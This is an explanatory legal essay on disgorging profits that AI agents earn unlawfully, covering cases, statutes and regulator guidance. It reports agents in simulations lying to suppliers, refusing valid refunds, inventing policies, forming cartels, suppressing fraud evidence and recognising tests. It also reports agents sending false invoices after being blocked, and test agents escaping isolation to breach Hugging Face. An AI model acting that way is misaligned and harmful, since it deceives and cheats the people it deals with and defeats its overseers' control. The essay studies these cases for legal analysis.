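# Should Companies Give Up the Profits Their AI Systems Earn by Breaking the Law?

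## What disgorgement is and why AI agents raise the question

Disgorgement is a court order that makes a wrongdoer give up the profit from prohibited conduct, regardless of how much the victims lost. American courts have long ordered it against trespassers, and since the 1970s against people who break securities law. Courts may now have reason to use it in cases involving AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as setting a price or answering a claim, without a person approving each step. An agent can break the law without anyone telling it to. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, points to research in which agents in simulated markets settled on inflated prices without being instructed to collude. The deployer, the company that uses the agent, keeps whatever the agent earns, and its managers may say, perhaps truthfully, that they knew nothing about the agent's conduct.

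(The phrase "algorithmic disgorgement" sounds like the same thing but usually means an order to destroy a model or algorithm. That is a model deletion order. It takes software from a company and leaves the past profit alone.)

### A retailer that never reads the logs

In an invented example, a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of refunds and tells it to maximise profit. The agent refuses 60,000 claims of $50 each. Of these, 40,000 are valid, so the retailer owes those customers their money. The other 20,000 are invalid, and the retailer has every right to refuse them. The agent logs each decision, but no manager ever reads the logs.

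The retailer's gain, meaning the extra net profit it made because of the prohibited conduct, is 40,000 × $50, or $2 million. The other $1 million of the $3 million it kept came from lawful refusals, so it doesn't count. Each wronged customer loses $50 and also $12.50 worth of time and trouble, on hold or writing a second complaint, so the total harm is 40,000 × $62.50, or $2.5 million. The harm exceeds the retailer's gain by $500,000 because nobody profits from the customers' lost time and trouble.

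The sums are this simple only because the example assumes that a lawful agent would have paid exactly those 40,000 claims and that the retailer lost no business through the refusals.

### What a court can order

A court that finds the retailer in the wrong might issue an injunction, an order to stop. The injunction would cover only the agent's future conduct, so the retailer would keep the $2 million.

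American courts ordinarily award compensatory damages, which aim to put the victim back where they would have been without the wrong, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). These damages cover past harm, and the size of that harm determines the amount. Here that means $62.50 a customer, or $2.5 million if every customer sued and won.

The amount of disgorgement depends on what the defendant gained from the wrong, and the claimant need not prove any loss. Traditional rules reach only the net profits that the unlawful conduct caused, not total revenue. So a court would take $2 million from the retailer and leave it the $1 million from the lawful refusals.

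*Unjust Enrichment* (2020), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, argues for gain-based remedies using a case that shows more clearly how much gain and harm can differ. The BNSF railway had agreed to run at most 350 train cars a week across the Swinomish tribe's reservation, but was running more than 1,200. The tribe had not alleged material harm to its land, so damages would probably be small, perhaps nominal. An order to give up the profit on the extra traffic could be for a substantial sum.

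A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state as punishment. A statute sets the amount, which can exceed both the wrongdoer's gain and the harm done. Blame plays its most explicit role here, because punishment presupposes someone who deserves it. Blame can also matter to damages, since a victim may have to prove carelessness to win, but the amount then depends on the loss.

Whether disgorgement should depend on blame is a harder question. *Unjust Enrichment* describes liability for an unjust gain as independent of blame, and applies the idea to a California case about unpaid wages, in which the majority did not want to expose employers who had made honest mistakes to punitive damages. According to the survey, a claim for the gain would have returned the value of the work without punishing anyone. That is a fair answer when the defendant holds something that belongs to the claimant, as the retailer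 does with the $50. It is less clearly right for every profit a company makes from an accidental breach, and some lawyers would take the full profit only from a defendant that knew about the breach.

In practice, courts have not always kept disgorgement separate from punishment. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Sripetch* recounts how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, persuaded lower courts from the 1970s onward to order disgorgement that no statute mentioned. The money often went to the Treasury and sometimes exceeded the profit. In 2017 the Court held that this kind of disgorgement was a civil penalty, at least for the purpose of time limits. In 2020 it limited the remedy to net profits "awarded for victims". If a court orders the retailer to pay $3 million, the $2 million it made in profit is disgorgement and the remaining million is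 a penalty, even if the judge calls the whole sum disgorgement.

### Whose conduct is it?

None of these orders applies to the retailer unless the law treats the agent's refusals as the retailer's own. Defendants have fared badly when they argued some version of "the software did it."

The best-known attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* recounts that a chatbot on the airline's website suggested a traveller could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the fares. The tribunal applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. According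 to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, it found that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information through the chatbot, and that the customer relied on the information and lost money.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", called it "a remarkable submission", and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Many retellings attribute the "separate legal entity" argument to the airline itself, including the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis that repeats it from a BBC article. But the phrase is the tribunal's interpretation, since the passage that Sookman (2024) reproduces in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation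 by an AI chatbot* begins "In effect, Air Canada suggests".

*Moffatt* is weak authority on its own because the tribunal hears small disputes and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, and a person at the airline decided to refuse the refund.

The second case involves decisions made on a large scale. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) picked out humanities grants to cancel. One staff member, Justin Fox, pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked it to say yes or no, with a short reason, to whether each related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The process flagged 1,057 grants, among them an exhibit on whaling and the restoration of the oldest building in Albany. When grantees sued, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. On 7 May 2026 the U.S. District Court for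 the Southern District of New York (2026) rejected that argument. Judge Colleen McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and wrote that no distinction could be drawn between the two. She added that every lawyer caught filing invented citations could have blamed ChatGPT in the same way.

Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's note on the ruling, tells companies to expect the same treatment. That is probably right, but not all of the ruling's reasoning applies to companies, because the defendant was the government and the claim was constitutional. McMahon also relied on how much the humans had done. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, defined the forbidden criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared the grant, and Fox testified to agreeing with classifications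 that the plaintiffs attacked. The retailer in the example also chose the tool and wrote the prompt, but its prompt asked for profit and did not mention refusing valid claims. A lawyer for the retailer would stress that difference, but would also have to explain why nobody checked a single refusal, since McMahon held the lack of meaningful review against DOGE.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which addresses an objection that the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had raised to the bill. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's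 analysis points out. The same analysis reports no example of a defendant winning with this defence.

In California, then, the retailer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, though in any claim where foreseeability matters, it could still argue that it had no way to foresee what happened.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is plainer still. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. In one worked example, an agent processes refunds, and the CMA advises that someone with suitable experience regularly review the exchanges and check that the agent's decisions fit each request. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding,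 but the CMA enforces consumer law and would bring the case.

American law as a whole has not settled who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. In a June 2026 survey of the field, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expected courts to apply familiar doctrines, especially agency law, and to ask whether the company had authorised the conduct. Responsibility can also extend beyond the company that deploys the system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against the vendor of an AI tool for screening job applicants, on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. Whether victims must prove fault is also disputed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts applying current law are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, which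 would leave victims to prove negligence.

Some scholars go further and think that the unpredictability of AI breaks the ordinary link between a company and the damage its system does. Herbosch (2025) argues the opposite in *Liability for AI Agents*: AI mostly resembles products that tort law already handles, and its problems with causation resemble those in medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain what a treatment did to the patient. For refunds the point hardly arises. The agent refused the claim and the customer did not get the money. Nor does much hang on negligence, since a shop that owes a refund generally owes it however carefully it came to refuse. On these facts attribution looks like the easy part. (Whether the law should also treat the company as *knowing* what its agent did is another matter, and a harder one.)

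### Liable for what?

Courts decide separately whether a company is responsible and whether it must give the money back.

*AMG Capital Management v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) shows that whether conduct is unlawful and whether a court can order repayment are separate questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, had sued a payday lender named Scott Tucker for deceptive practices. The trial court ordered Tucker to stop and to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed because the section the FTC had used, 13(b), did not authorise such payments. The Court held that the power to seek an injunction did not include the power to take money, but it did not find the lending lawful. The FTC can still get money by another route,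 but Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that the agency must first issue a cease and desist order through its own proceedings.

*Sripetch* was again a dispute only over money, but this time the agency won. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run fraudulent schemes with the shares of at least 20 penny-stock companies. He consented to judgment and agreed that the court could order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he objected that the agency had not shown that investors lost anything. In June 2026 a unanimous Court held that the SEC did not have to show this. Under equity, the body of law from which disgorgement comes, courts have traditionally taken a wrongdoer's gain even when the victim lost nothing.

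So a company that broke the law can keep its profit, or lose it even if nobody proved a loss, depending largely on which agency sues and under which statute. *Sripetch* concerns the SEC's powers over securities fraud. An FTC case against the refund retailer would first face the limits set in *AMG*.

The legal authorities on AI have so far rarely addressed profit. Moffatt sought the difference between two fares, according to Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. The airline paid $812.02, including tribunal fees, and the amount did not depend on what it might have earned from other customers who believed the chatbot. The New York case ended in a permanent injunction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and there was no commercial profit to take. Assembly Bill 316 refers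 throughout to "harm to the plaintiff". Its bar would seem to cover a customer's suit over a refused refund, but it is unclear from the text whether it would cover a suit for the retailer's profit by a public agency that has suffered no harm itself. The CMA warns of compensation and of fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Because the maximum fine depends on turnover rather than gain, a retailer with a turnover of $100 million could be fined up to $10 million whether it gained $2 million, as in the example, or $200.

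The gap matters more when an agent wrongs many people by a small amount each. Moffatt went to a tribunal over $880, but fewer people will do so over $62.50. If 1% of the wronged customers sue the retailer and all of them win, it pays 400 × $62.50, or $25,000, and is still $1,975,000 ahead.

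## How AI agents have made money by deceiving and colluding

The refund retailer is fictional, but AI agents running simulated shops have refused refunds in much the same way without being told to. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, and Harper Jung, a PhD student there, asked 20 commercial AI models to run a vending machine business for a simulated year and maximise profit. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers online, negotiate wholesale prices, set retail prices and deal with complaints. Some agents operated alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals.

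The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Their instructions neither told them to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it. A manager who tells a real agent only to maximise profit gives it much the same instruction. Unlike in experiments on people who delegate to AI, no human participant stood to gain from cheating, so a human's hint can't explain the misconduct.

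Agents refused customers refunds by telling them that a defect was normal product variation. They also invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In the shared markets, some agents fixed prices with competitors, and three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel collapsed when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

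Each agent in the simulation paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the tokens it used (the units of text a model reads and writes), so even thinking about a complaint cost money. The reasoning logs show that some agents weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. An agent that stops checking claims can refuse valid and invalid ones alike without lying to customers, as the fictional retailer's agent did.

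Soltes says the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents chose it to maximise profit. He adds that the logs can sometimes read like evidence of *mens rea*, the criminal-law term for a guilty mind. But misconduct intended to raise profit may still fail to do so. The Gazette reports a "broad pattern" of misconduct but gives no rates for each model and no figure for what the misconduct earned, so it is unclear whether most of the 20 models cheated occasionally or a few cheated constantly.

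Soltes thinks it may be simplest to hold the managers who oversee the software responsible for what it does. But he adds that if a person must check every decision, the company loses much of the saving from using an agent.

### Price floors and a manager who never steps in

Soltes and Jung worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they run businesses. Andon's own test, *Vending-Bench 2*, also has a model run a vending machine for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

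In July 2026 Andon put three models into the arena: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also email "management", which never intervened. Every email got the same automatic reply, quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026): "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

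GPT-5.6 Sol soon proposed a cartel. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and it suggested that nobody sell below $2.15, according to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) reproduces on a blog. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, according to Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the TechCrunch story. Opus 5 accused its rival of manipulation, but promised not to report it to management because the move was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification.

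Opus 5 behaved worse than either rival on several counts. TechRepublic reports that it made up competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but later proposed splitting up products and setting price floors. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.

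Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. A company could have chosen the model for that reason.

Not all of the reported misconduct would be illegal, though. Andon counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. If a truce is an agreement on prices, the antitrust problem is the agreement itself, and breaking it usually helps customers. American law generally condemns price fixing between competitors even when the scheme fails, so a cartel that collapses before anyone overpays can be unlawful without leaving any profit for a court to take.

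Another limit of the July runs is that the management channel was silent. The runs are a fair model of a company that ignores its agent's reports, which TechRepublic considers a common failure, but they are much weaker evidence about a company that answers them. Explicit rules may also help. TechRepublic cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

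Newer models have improved in some ways and worsened in others. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon had seen lie to suppliers.

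### Auctions and trading floors

Collusion has also turned up in simulated markets other than vending machines. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which every participant was an agent built on a large language model. The experimenters gave the agents correlated private valuations (what the item was worth to each of them). The agents could send each other messages, and no prompt suggested collusion. All the models tested used the messages to negotiate price floors, and then enforced them.

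The result is striking, but the design made cartels easy to maintain. It included no scripted participants, so an agent that proposed a price floor never faced a rival that ignored its messages and competed.

Researchers at the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology also observed collusion in simulated financial markets, where AI trading agents fixed prices and made a collective profit, according to Fortune (2025). It is less clear that the Bay Street Triumvirate's collusion was profitable.

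Losing money may also push agents towards misconduct. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. It found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and that the available options were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. In *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), a majority of 16 models suppressed evidence of fraud to protect a company's profit.

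### Did the cheating pay?

Whether cheating increased these agents' earnings matters for disgorgement. The best evidence on this is Andon's results for single models, averaged over several solo runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon reports, solo and arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
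| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

GPT-6 Astra, the model that earned the most, never lied. This is good evidence that an agent can do well in this simulation without deceit. But Astra may simply be better at running a shop and might have earned even more by lying, so its success is weak evidence that deceit doesn't pay.

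Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't settle the matter either. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but both figures come from solo runs, where there were no rivals to collude with, so giving up cartels doesn't explain the gap. (TechRepublic wrongly attributes Opus 5's figure to the competitive runs.) An earlier comparison better fits the pessimistic view that honesty lowers earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than previous models and also performed worse. But GPT-6 Sol, which lied, made half as much again as GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody knows how much of the increase came from lying rather than from being a newer model. The scores are also noisy. Andon gives Opus 5's average as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094 and GPT-5.6 Sol's as $9,619 plus or minus $1,338, so even the order of those two is uncertain.

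A better experiment would run the same model many times, with and without a rule against misconduct, and compare the balances.

Some individual lies do seem to have made money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The model probably didn't just misremember, since Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The lie saved at most 35 cents per soda relative to the old price, because the new supplier might have offered a discount anyway to win the business.

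The refunds in the July arena runs were surprisingly small. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a run, while Opus 5 refunded $8.54, or about $1.40 a run. If both faced similar complaints, Opus 5 saved around $108 a run by withholding refunds. That is roughly 1.5% of its final balance, which TechFeed puts at about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished ahead with about $7,400, so Opus 5 would probably have come second even if it had paid the refunds. A saving of 1.5% might still matter to a chain with thousands of machines.

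### Outside the simulator

None of this shows how often agents cheat in real businesses. Simulated customers lose nothing, and an agent may recognise that it is in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon's finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and even recalled details from the paper about it. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier went bust, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. An agent that believes it is being tested might cheat more freely because no real person would be harmed, or behave better because its conduct may be marked. The misconduct rate in a simulation could therefore be higher or lower than in real businesses.

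There are few documented cases of agents cheating for profit in live deployment, and the clearest comes from a staged test. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 of real money, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. An agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News and spammed them.

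The agents earned no revenue. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, and the exercise lost nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. False invoices on this scale would be a serious matter for a real company, but disgorgement would have taken nothing from the company because there was no profit to give up.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon's own live test, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. This time the agents had to avoid cold outreach, offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The results page, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lists a printer of same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

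Other real shops run by AI agents have been tiny. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the store that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. Andon monitors its machines for misbehaviour such as scamming customers, which an ordinary business might never think to do.

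The shortage of reported live cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because a company that never reads its agent's logs has nothing to report, and one that does read them has little reason to publish what it finds. In the Bottleneck test, one of the people spammed started a public thread to complain. But a customer who is refused a $50 refund sees only that refusal, and can't easily tell whether the agent refuses everyone or made an honest mistake.

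## The view that companies should give up every unlawful gain, whatever they knew

Supporters of strict disgorgement think a company should give up an unlawful gain whether or not it knew of the conduct. A customer who can't tell why an AI agent refused a refund is unlikely to sue, and even less likely to find out what the managers knew. Supporters think neither problem should decide who keeps the money. In their view, the retailer in the refund example should give up the $2 million it kept because it owed that money to customers.

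This view rests partly on an old maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong. In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, the law scholars Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan illustrate it with *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who poisoned his grandfather to inherit the estate. State law did not bar a murderer from inheriting, but the court made him give up the inheritance. The two scholars argue that a legal system that lets wrongdoers keep their profits gives people a reason to do wrong.

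*Riggs* is a poor comparison for the retailer, though, because the grandson knew what he was doing. A mistaken payment is a better one. If a bank credits $500 to the wrong account, the account holder has to return it, even if she did nothing wrong and never noticed the money. Few people would call that a punishment, since she ends up with what she had before. Similarly, an order to give up the $2 million leaves the retailer with what it would have had if its agent had obeyed the law and paid the money out.

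Strict disgorgement also works when victims stay at home. If few of the retailer's wronged customers sue, damages leave it with nearly all of its gain. A public agency with the power to seek disgorgement could instead go through the agent's logs and add up the valid claims that the agent refused. It would not need to ask anyone how long they had spent on hold. Nor would it need to search managers' emails for evidence of what they knew, which may not exist if nobody ever read the logs. (The logs themselves do have to exist, and someone has to be able to tell which claims were valid.)

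American law already makes people give up a few kinds of profit, whatever they knew. For example, insiders who buy and sell their company's shares within six months must hand over the profit even if they had no inside information.

### Profit without a proven loss

The practical argument became stronger on 4 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Sripetch*. Waznik and Mitchell recount that Ongkaruck Sripetch's frauds included "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. Sripetch argued that without proof of investors' losses there were no victims to receive the money. The argument was reasonable to try, because the Court had limited the remedy in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) by requiring that the money go to victims, and someone who lost nothing is not obviously a victim.

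Federal appeals courts had split on whether proof of financial harm was required. According to Mondaq, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, required it in *Govil*. The First Circuit, based in Boston, did not require it in *Navellier*, and the Ninth Circuit sided with the First when it ruled against Sripetch. A promoter in Manhattan could therefore keep a profit that a promoter in Los Angeles would have to give up.

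Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, sided with the First and Ninth Circuits. His central reason, quoted in Cadigan, Shah and Skey's *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (2026), was that traditional equitable principles "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss". Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026) explains that a victim under *Liu* is someone whose legally protected interests the defendant violated, even if that person lost no money.

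An invented case shows how this can happen. A promoter falsely claims that a mining company has struck gold, and sells a million of its shares for $1 each, when they would otherwise have sold for 40 cents. A month later the company does strike gold, and the shares rise to $1.20. The deceived investors are 20 cents a share ahead, and the promoter has made $600,000 by lying. Under *Govil* the promoter had a decent argument for keeping that money, but the argument no longer works.

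If courts carried the same reasoning beyond securities law, it would help an agency that can't find out who lost what, but only to a limited extent. If a real agent lied to get a discount, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with a simulated soda supplier, a regulator might not have to prove that the supplier lost money. But it would still have to prove that the lie caused the discount. Not knowing whether it did would hold up a claim for the company's gain as well as one for the supplier's loss.

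To win, the SEC also conceded that disgorgement reaches only the net profits that the violation caused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* (2026). At the hearing, Gorsuch told the SEC's lawyer that an agency seeking an equitable remedy has "got to behave".

Sidley's *Supreme Court Upholds SEC Authority to Obtain Disgorgement Without Actual Loss* points out that the justices assumed, without deciding, that disgorgement in SEC cases is still an equitable remedy. If a later court decides it is not, defendants may be entitled to a jury. The Supreme Court also declined to consider violations that invade nobody's protected interests, because Sripetch had not disputed that his victims' interests were violated. It may therefore be unclear whether a deployer must give up the money it saves when its agent files a mandatory report late.

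The main limit is that *Sripetch* concerned securities fraud, not AI. Newsday (2026) reports that Sripetch had pleaded guilty to selling unregistered securities and was sentenced to 21 months in prison, and that the order he challenged was for more than $3 million including interest. The Court did not hold that a company must give up profits from conduct it knew nothing about.

The crime he admitted does give the strict view some support. In a civil case, the SEC can prove an unregistered sale without showing that the seller meant to break the law, and courts can order the seller to disgorge the profit.

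### Innocent people holding tainted money

American courts also take money from people who have broken no law. Suppose a fraudster gives $200,000 of the proceeds to a spouse who knows nothing about the fraud. The SEC can name the spouse as a relief defendant, meaning someone who is not accused of wrongdoing but holds money that came from it. Under the test the Second Circuit set out in *SEC v. Cavanagh* (1998), a court can order a relief defendant to pay if that person received ill-gotten funds and has no legitimate claim to them, regardless of what the person knew.

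The second part protects people who gave something in return. If the fraudster paid a plumber $5,000 for $5,000 worth of work, the plumber keeps the money.

The refund retailer would do badly under this test, because it gave customers nothing for the $2 million it withheld. A shop whose agent joined a price cartel would do better. If it sold drinks for $2.15 that would have cost $1.90 under competition, it would have a legitimate claim to $1.90 a bottle, because its customers got their drinks, but no claim to the other 25 cents.

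The comparison with relief defendants isn't perfect. The SEC has to prove that someone committed fraud before it can collect from the spouse, but when an AI agent breaks the law there may be no guilty person. Unlike the spouse, the retailer is not a bystander, since it put the agent to work and wrote its instructions. The strict view needs the comparison only to show that innocence alone does not give anyone a right to keep money.

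That is enough for refunds, which a shop owes regardless of fault, but not for violations that the law defines by intent, such as most fraud. In those cases, a court would have to find intent before it could call the gain unlawful, and it is unclear whether an agent's reasoning logs could establish it.

### How much an innocent company should pay

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan ask when developers, the companies that build AI models, should have to pay for a benefit they received without permission. They focus on the training of models on text and pictures whose creators were never paid. In their example, a man named Bob faints in the street and a passing doctor saves his life. Bob has done nothing wrong, but he owes the doctor money because he didn't pay for the treatment and the doctor didn't offer it as a gift.

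Bob owes only the market price of the treatment, not the value of his life. A thief, by contrast, can lose both the stolen property and any profit it later produced. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan treat the training of AI models like Bob's case and would have developers pay creators roughly the market value of their contribution. They decline to call training a wrong because they find that legally unconvincing and fear that taking all the profits, along with other enhanced remedies, could make the technology prohibitively expensive to develop.

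This supports the strict view less than it first seems to. The two scholars agree that a company can owe money without having done wrong, but they would have it pay a fair price and keep the rest of the profit.

Strict disgorgement and payment at market value give the same result for refunds, because the fair price of a $50 refund is $50. They give different results if the retailer's agent, without any manager knowing, uses customers' purchase histories to target adverts without the consent that the law requires. Suppose the retailer makes an extra $300,000 from 50,000 customers, who lose no money and would each have agreed in return for a $1 voucher. Under strict disgorgement, the retailer gives up the full $300,000. Under payment at market value, it pays $50,000 and keeps $250,000 that it made by breaking the law.

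A supporter of strict disgorgement would object that if companies owe only the ordinary price for what they take, they can take it first and pay only if they get caught. This objection is strong when the company knows what its agent is doing, but weaker when it doesn't, because a company can't plan to exploit a violation it is unaware of, although it can decide not to look for any.

Another difference between developers and deployers weakens the deployers' case for leniency. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan treat training leniently partly because they doubt that it breaks the law, whereas the agent in the advert example plainly broke the law. Their framework might therefore class the retailer as a wrongdoer, who must give up all gains. But their examples of wrongdoing are theft and murder, and an unwitting breach by software fits poorly with those.

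Gordon-Tapiero (2025), in *Unreal and Unjust*, goes further, arguing that courts should take profits from companies whose tools make deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) at their victims' expense. Gordon-Tapiero argues that an enrichment can be unjust because of how it came about, however the recipient behaved, which comes close to the strict view. But Gordon-Tapiero's explanation of why deepfake profits are unjust still depends on the company's behaviour. It cites "dangerous design choices", such as leaving out watermarks that would identify an image as AI-generated, and concludes that a company which makes such choices "has behaved in an unjust way".

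Its practical points carry over to deployers better. The harms of deepfakes are often emotional, spread over many people or still in the future, while the profits are money that a few companies already have. Refunds partly fit this pattern, because the losses are small and spread over many customers while one company has all the profit. Gordon-Tapiero also notes that attorneys general can sue when no individual is able or willing to, as they did over tobacco.

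The article also counts as a gain the money a company saves by neglecting safety. This is doubtful in the retailer's case. If it saves $90,000 a year by employing nobody to check refusals, that saving is unlawful only if the law required the checks. If the law required only that the retailer pay valid claims, the unlawful gain is the $2 million in unpaid refunds, and the $90,000 is a lawful saving on staff.

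### California's claim on OpenAI's profits

Money saved on safety may matter in a lawsuit against OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from what the state considers risky business practices.

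The attack took place in July, during tests of experimental models. Agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents were involved, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

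The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on two state statutes. It argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its customers and the public with assurances of secure test environments and constant monitoring, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions by running tests that endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Besides disgorgement, the state is seeking an injunction and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

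OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address it since the attack. The company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. It says it will keep working with Bonta's office.

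Under strict disgorgement, none of this would affect what OpenAI owes. A company still has its unlawful gains even if it has since improved its safeguards or its rivals have the same problem.

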